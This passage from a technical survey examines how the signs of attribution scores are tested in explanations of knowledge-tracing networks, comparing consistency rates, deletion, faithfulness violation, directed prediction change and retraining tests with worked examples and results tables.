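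This is good evidence about the signs of the largest scores. If those signs were wrong, the deletions would have pushed the forecast probabilities further from one half and left the predicted outcomes unchanged. Shorter records can't explain the drop, because random deletion shortens them equally. But the 2009 ASSISTments data probably contains copied rows, which may have made the drop larger there, because deletion can remove the copy of the answer to be predicted.

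The test reveals much less about the other signs. Suppose a student has 12 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and the network predicts success. An accurate explanation ranks the right answers first and the wrong answers last. If an explanation gave the wrong answers small positive scores, the first 12 deletions would be the same, but the consistency rate would fall from 100% to 86%.

Random deletion is also a weak baseline. Suppose a record has eight right answers that each add 0.25 to the logit and six wrong answers that each subtract 0.20, for a total of 0.80. Deleting five right answers lowers the logit to −0.45 and reverses the forecast, while deleting five random answers lowers it only to 0.51 on average. Deleting right answers without computing any attributions would therefore easily beat random deletion. A fairer baseline would delete random right answers when the network predicts success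 and random wrong answers when it predicts failure.

### How newer explainers are evaluated

Later work on knowledge tracing has largely replaced the consistency rate with deletion. Neither the 2023 study nor the 2025 study of extended LSTMs by Wang and colleagues reports a consistency rate. Wang and colleagues computed scores with three attribution methods and used them to delete up to eight answers from correctly predicted sequences. With all three methods, this reduced accuracy much more than random deletion did.

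In *Priority Guided Explanation for Knowledge Tracing with Dual Ranking and Similarity Consistency*, Li, Zhang and colleagues evaluate their explanations with two measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in AUC after removing the most important answers, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall in AUC after removing the unimportant ones, so lower is better. The table shows results for DKT on the 2009 ASSISTments data.

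| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| LIME | 0.079 | 0.012 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.147 | −0.098 |
| Li and colleagues, without direction | 0.058 | −0.003 |

Their method learns an importance score between 0 and 1 for each answer, so no score is negative and the consistency test doesn't apply. The method does, however, use direction when it learns the scores. Removing the most important answers should lower the predicted chance of success if the student's next answer is right, and raise it if the next answer is wrong. The last row shows how much this helps. The published score omits the direction, so a teacher who sees a score of 0.9 learns that an answer mattered, but not whether it raised or lowered the predicted chance of success.

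The formula takes the direction from the student's actual next answer (the true label) rather than the network's forecast. This may explain why removing "unimportant" answers raised the AUC by 0.098. For a student who gets the next answer right, answers that pull the forecast down rank as unimportant, so removing them moves the forecast towards the true outcome. If Li and colleagues used the true labels of test students, the gain comes partly from information that the network never had. A comparison based on the network's own forecast would avoid this problem.

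Another disadvantage of AUC as a measure of direction is that it wouldn't change if removing an answer lowered every student's predicted chance by the same amount.

### The faithfulness violation test

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) separates two properties that deletion tests mix together. Importance correlation means that inputs with larger effects get larger scores. Polarity consistency means that the sign of an input's score matches the direction of its effect.

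Their test checks the polarity of one input in each example, the one with the largest score when signs are ignored. Let $w(x_i)$ be the score of input $x_i$, let $x^*$ be the input with the largest $|w(x_i)|$, and let $\hat y$ be the class that the model predicts. Removing $x^*$ changes the model's confidence in that class by

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

and the explanation violates polarity consistency if

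$$w(x^*)\,\Delta C < 0$$

Removing an input with a positive score should lower the model's confidence, which makes $\Delta C$ positive. In the seven-question record, question 7 has the largest relevance, 0.58, and the forecast is 0.746. The explanation would pass if removing question 7 lowered the forecast to 0.62 ($\Delta C = 0.126$) and fail if removing it raised the forecast to 0.80 ($\Delta C = -0.054$).

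In knowledge tracing, $f$ should be the predicted chance of success even when the network predicts failure, to match what relevance refers to.

Liu and colleagues applied the test to nine explanation methods on six kinds of task. The table gives the share of violations for attention weights and three variations on them. Yelp contains reviews with ratings, AG News contains news stories with topics, and VQA 2.0 contains questions about pictures.

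| Explanation | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

Raw attention is always positive, so it violates polarity consistency whenever the input with the most attention lowers the model's confidence. For example, one Yelp review praised the service but also contained the words "horrible garbage", and the model classified it as negative. The praise and the insult had opposite effects on that prediction, but raw attention gave both a positive weight.

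A low violation ratio can come from a better choice of top input as well as from a more accurate sign, as the third row of the table shows. Multiplying attention by the size of the gradient still gives no negative scores, yet it reduces violations by a third to three quarters. It can do this only by ranking a different input first, one that more often supports the prediction.

Liu and colleagues also compared their test with four common measures of faithfulness, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They grouped examples by how often the explanations violated polarity consistency, and found that explanations with no violations scored nearly the same on the other measures as those that always had one. On two models that answer questions about pictures, raw attention had violations in about 40% of cases, but it matched or beat attention × gradient on some of the common measures.

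The common measures remove many inputs and average the results. In the examples Liu and colleagues inspected, lower-ranked inputs often had the right sign even when the top one didn't, so the average hid the error. This matters especially for explanations that people read, because readers usually look at the top input first.

The ratios also depend on the model. Integrated gradients had violations in 4% of cases for one model and 23% for another. On two sets of reviews, violations became more common for almost every method as Liu and colleagues added layers to the network. They tested a version of LRP for transformers, but not the LSTM rules that Lu and colleagues use. These results therefore don't establish the violation ratio for a knowledge-tracing network.

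### An answer that passes one check and fails the other

The violation test examines one score per record, but a researcher can apply the same idea to every answer. Let $x^{(t)}$ be the record with answer $t$ removed or replaced, and let $z$ be the logit. The share of answers whose signs match the network's response is

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[R_t\,\big(z(x)-z(x^{(t)})\big) > 0\big]$$

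This measure is the consistency rate with the change in the logit in place of the student's mark. It needs one extra run of the network per answer, or about 480,000 runs for the 34,311 sequences in the 2020 test. The published deletion tests don't provide this rate because they remove answers cumulatively, and only from one end of the list.

The two rates can differ for a single record. For example, an LSTM might have one hidden unit, an input gate of 0.5, an output gate of 0.9 and an output weight of 4, with no biases or recurrent weight. A student correctly answers a question on subtraction and then one on rectangles. The next question is on subtraction. The subtraction answer puts 1.0 into the candidate, and the rectangle answer puts in 0.2.

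The forget gate is normally 0.8, but an answer about rectangles lowers it to 0.3. The network has learned to drop part of its memory when the topic changes. After both answers, the cell state is

$$0.3 \times 0.381 + 0.5 \times 0.197 = 0.114 + 0.099 = 0.213$$

The logit is 0.76, and the predicted chance of success is 68%. LRP divides the logit in proportion to the two terms, so the subtraction answer gets a relevance of 0.41 and the rectangle answer gets 0.35. Both answers are right and both scores are positive, which makes the consistency rate 100%.

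Changing the rectangle answer gives a different picture:

| Change to the rectangle answer | Logit | Predicted chance | Does the positive sign pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 68% | |
| Replace it with an empty input | 1.06 | 74% | no |
| Cut it from the record | 1.31 | 79% | no |
| Keep the question, make the mark wrong | 0.06 | 51% | yes |

Without the rectangle answer, the network keeps more of its memory of the subtraction answer and predicts success more confidently. The rectangle answer therefore lowered the prediction overall. LRP doesn't capture this effect because it assigns no relevance to gates.

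Gradient × input does include the effect on the gate, and it gives the rectangle answer a score of −0.28 if the forget gate follows the usual $\sigma$ formula. Its consistency rate is then only 50%, although both its signs match the effect of removing each answer. Someone who chose between the two methods by their consistency rates would pick the one with the wrong sign.

The violation test wouldn't catch the error either, because it checks only the subtraction answer, which has the larger relevance. Cutting that answer lowers the logit from 0.76 to 0.35, as its positive sign implies, so the whole record passes.

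The last row of the table shows that the sign of the effect depends on the replacement. If the student had got the rectangle question wrong, the network would have dropped the same memory and also received negative evidence. The right answer helped compared with a wrong answer but hurt compared with no answer. LRP and gradient × input both measure from an input of zero, so the empty input is the appropriate comparison for their signs here.

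### When replacement can raise or lower an input

Removing an answer that has a one-slot code always changes a 1 to a 0, but other inputs can move in either direction, and a sign test has to allow for this. For example, if a network receives the time a student took to answer, replacing that time with the average raises it for fast students and lowers it for slow ones.

*The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of an attribution's sign. For a local method such as the plain gradient, a positive score means that increasing the input would raise the output. For a method with a reference input, such as integrated gradients, a positive score means that the difference between the actual input and the reference raised the output.

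Suppose each extra unit of time lowers the logit by 0.3, and a student was two units faster than average. The gradient is −0.3, but the student's speed added 0.6 to the logit, so integrated gradients gives a score of +0.6. An ordinary removal test checks whether removing an input with a positive score lowers the output and removing one with a negative score raises it. Replacing the student's time with the average lowers the logit by 0.6, so integrated gradients would pass and the gradient would fail, although both describe the network correctly.

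Iselborn and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the change in the output by two signs:

$$\text{DPC}_t = \mathrm{sign}(a_i)\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\Delta x_i)\cdot(s_t - s_{t-1})$$

Here $a_i$ is the score of the input that changes at step $t$, $\Delta x_i$ is the change in that input, and $s_t$ is the model's output after the step. In the example, the gradient is negative, the input rises, and the output falls, so the product is positive and the sign is right.

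Iselborn and colleagues tested 4,744 configurations of attribution methods on credit records and pictures of skin lesions. For a linear model, the gradient is known to be a correct local explanation. It did barely better than random scores on the ordinary measure, which ignores the two signs, but clearly better than the other methods on Directed Prediction Change (DPC). However, DPC often ranked a version of SHAP below random scores on the credit data, because SHAP's signs refer to a difference from a reference. They therefore recommend using the two measures together.

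DPC is also faster than Infidelity, an older measure that changes inputs at random and needs many samples to give stable results. For the skin pictures, DPC used 40 model runs per explanation instead of 640, and the median running time fell from 95 minutes to about 10.

The results were weaker for images than for tabular data. Each step of the image test changes a whole region, and DPC sums the region's scores and its input changes before taking their signs, so opposite signs within a region can cancel out. The same problem arises in knowledge tracing when a network represents each answer as a learned vector with many components. For one-hot codes, the gradient and gradient × input have the same sign for the active slot, so the correction makes no difference.

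### Retraining the network after removal

A network may predict poorly on a record with missing answers because it was never trained on one like it. Remove-and-retrain tests avoid this problem by also deleting the inputs ranked most important by the explanation from the training data, training a new network, and measuring how much worse it predicts. If the explanation correctly identified the important inputs, the new network should do badly.

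Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, show that negative scores can make this test unreliable. The standard procedure removes inputs from the highest score to the lowest, so inputs with large negative scores stay in the data longest. These inputs often contain a lot of information about the outcome, and the new network learns to use it.

A test that deletes the top-ranked inputs and retrains the network can reject an accurate explanation. In knowledge tracing, suppose strong students have two right answers and one wrong one, weak students have one right answer and two wrong ones, and the network predicts success only for the strong students. An accurate explanation ranks right answers highest for predictions of success and wrong answers highest for predictions of failure. Deleting the top two answers leaves each strong student with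 one wrong answer and each weak student with one right answer. A new network can learn from these that a wrong answer predicts success, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the test would reject the explanation.

Cai and colleagues found the same kind of distortion in real networks. On three image datasets, all three attribution methods tested did worse than random removal under the standard procedure. They propose two remedies. The first ranks inputs by the absolute size of their scores, so inputs with large negative scores are removed too. The second keeps only the highest-scoring inputs and measures how well a network retrained on them performs. In this second test, integrated gradients consistently outperformed the two simpler gradient methods, as expected from its theory.

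Neither remedy tests whether a negative score is correct. Ranking by absolute value discards the signs, so a method that reversed the sign of every score would get the same result. Keeping the highest scores examines only the inputs at the positive end.

Padi and colleagues avoid the leak in their knowledge-tracing study by removing the same features from every student's data. Their model uses 13 features, such as a student's earlier accuracy on the skill and the difficulty of the problem. With all 13, it had an AUC of 0.777 on the 2012 ASSISTments data. The table shows the AUC after they removed the top features and retrained the model.

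| Features removed | SHAP | Split gain | Permutation | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.750 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.596 | 0.568 | 0.688 |

Split gain measures how much a feature improves the fit of the decision trees, and permutation importance measures how much worse the predictions get when a researcher shuffles the feature's values. Neither indicates whether a feature raises or lowers a particular prediction. Their rankings did about as well as SHAP's, so a method can pass this test without information about direction.

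The removal test still exposed a mistake in the data, because an early version of the difficulty features accidentally revealed each answer's own mark. But Padi and colleagues didn't use removal to check the direction of any effect. Their signed SHAP scores suggest that a long gap since a student's last answer of any kind lowers predictions in the 2009 data and raises them in the 2012 data. They also show explanations for three individual students, but state that they didn't test the stability or faithfulness of explanations at that level. The consistency rate concerns individual explanations like these, which are the ones a teacher would see.

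### Importance without direction

An experiment on a language model shows that a method can identify important features moderately well even when its signs carry no information about the direction of their effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal state as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. A separate classifier predicts from these features whether a film review is positive, and SHAP explains that classifier.

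The study then changes one feature at a time inside the language model GPT-2 Small and measures how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifts. The table gives correlations between the scores and these shifts for 116 features. The importance column ignores signs, and the direction column includes them.

| Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.26 | −0.05 |
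| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, small neural classifier | 0.28 | −0.16 |

SHAP identified influential features slightly better than chance, but its signs didn't match the direction of those features' effects. The classifier's weights had the right signs but didn't identify influential features better than chance. Which method a researcher would prefer therefore depends on whether they test only importance or only direction.

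The low values for direction could occur even if SHAP made no errors. For a linear classifier, SHAP gives the exact contribution of each feature, so its signs are correct for the classifier. But the experiment measures the language model, which may use the features differently. The way the study combined the scores probably matters more. It averaged signed SHAP scores over 2,000 reviews. For a linear classifier, each average equals the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's mean in those reviews and its mean in the reference sample. Both samples come from the same collection, so the difference should be close to zero, and its sign can be due to chance.

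Scores for individual reviews did better on direction than the averaged scores. For the linear classifier, their correlation with the measured shifts among active features was 0.14, compared with −0.31 for the averaged scores. On importance, the averaged scores did as well or better. Averaging signed relevance over many students could create the same problem in knowledge tracing. The consistency rate avoids it by comparing signs within each record before averaging.

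Agreement between methods could not replace an intervention. SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient × input had rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80 with each other for the neural classifier, but none correlated significantly with the direction of the measured effects.

The study also edited reviews so that the cause of a change was known. When it added a clause that expressed a feeling, SHAP identified the features that had changed with an AUC of 0.79. When it deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the AUC was 0.52, close to chance, even though the language model responded in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions. SHAP probably did worse on deletions because deleting a word changes many features by a small amount. In knowledge tracing, it would be worth inserting answers as well as removing them, as Lee and colleagues did when they trained networks to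 respond in the expected direction.

### What removal can hide

Removing an answer can produce a record that no student would have. In the ASSISTments problem sets, students finish a skill after three right answers in a row. Suppose a student gets two questions right, one wrong and then three right. Deleting the wrong answer leaves five right answers in a row, which the software normally prevents. The network may respond to this unusual run rather than to the loss of the wrong answer, so the measured direction could be misleading.

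Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and try to reduce it by averaging the results of three ways of removing an input, which are cutting it out, setting its attention to zero, and replacing it with a blank. An average depends less on any one choice, but it can hide disagreement between the results. In the rectangle example, cutting the answer and blanking it both raised the logit, while changing the mark lowered it. Reporting the three results separately would show that the sign depends on the comparison.

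Cai and colleagues argue that the replacement should match the attribution method's reference input, because a score only has meaning relative to that reference. If integrated gradients compares each answer with an average student's, a removed answer should also be replaced with the average value. A mismatch can make a correct sign look wrong. Retraining makes the altered records resemble the training data, but the new network may use the remaining answers differently from the original, so the result no longer concerns only the network being explained.

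Interactions between answers cause a different problem. Suppose a network predicts an 80% chance of success if the record contains at least one right answer on subtraction, and 40% otherwise. If a student has two such answers, removing either one leaves the prediction at 80%, but removing both lowers it to 40%. The violation test doesn't count a change of zero as a violation, so it would pass any sign for these answers.

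The effects of two inputs can also cancel. Cai and colleagues use the function $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ at the point (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference. Integrated gradients gives both inputs a score of zero. Replacing one input with zero raises the output from 0 to 1, but replacing both leaves it at 0, so whether an input appears to matter depends on whether the other is replaced too.

Removing groups of answers reveals such effects, but the number of groups grows quickly. A record with 14 answers has 91 pairs and more than 16,000 possible subsets. A practical compromise is to remove each answer alone, then remove all the answers on the same skill together, since those are the most likely to substitute for one another. If removing the group has a clear effect but removing each member alone doesn't, the individual signs are uncertain, and neither the marks nor the single removals would show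 why.
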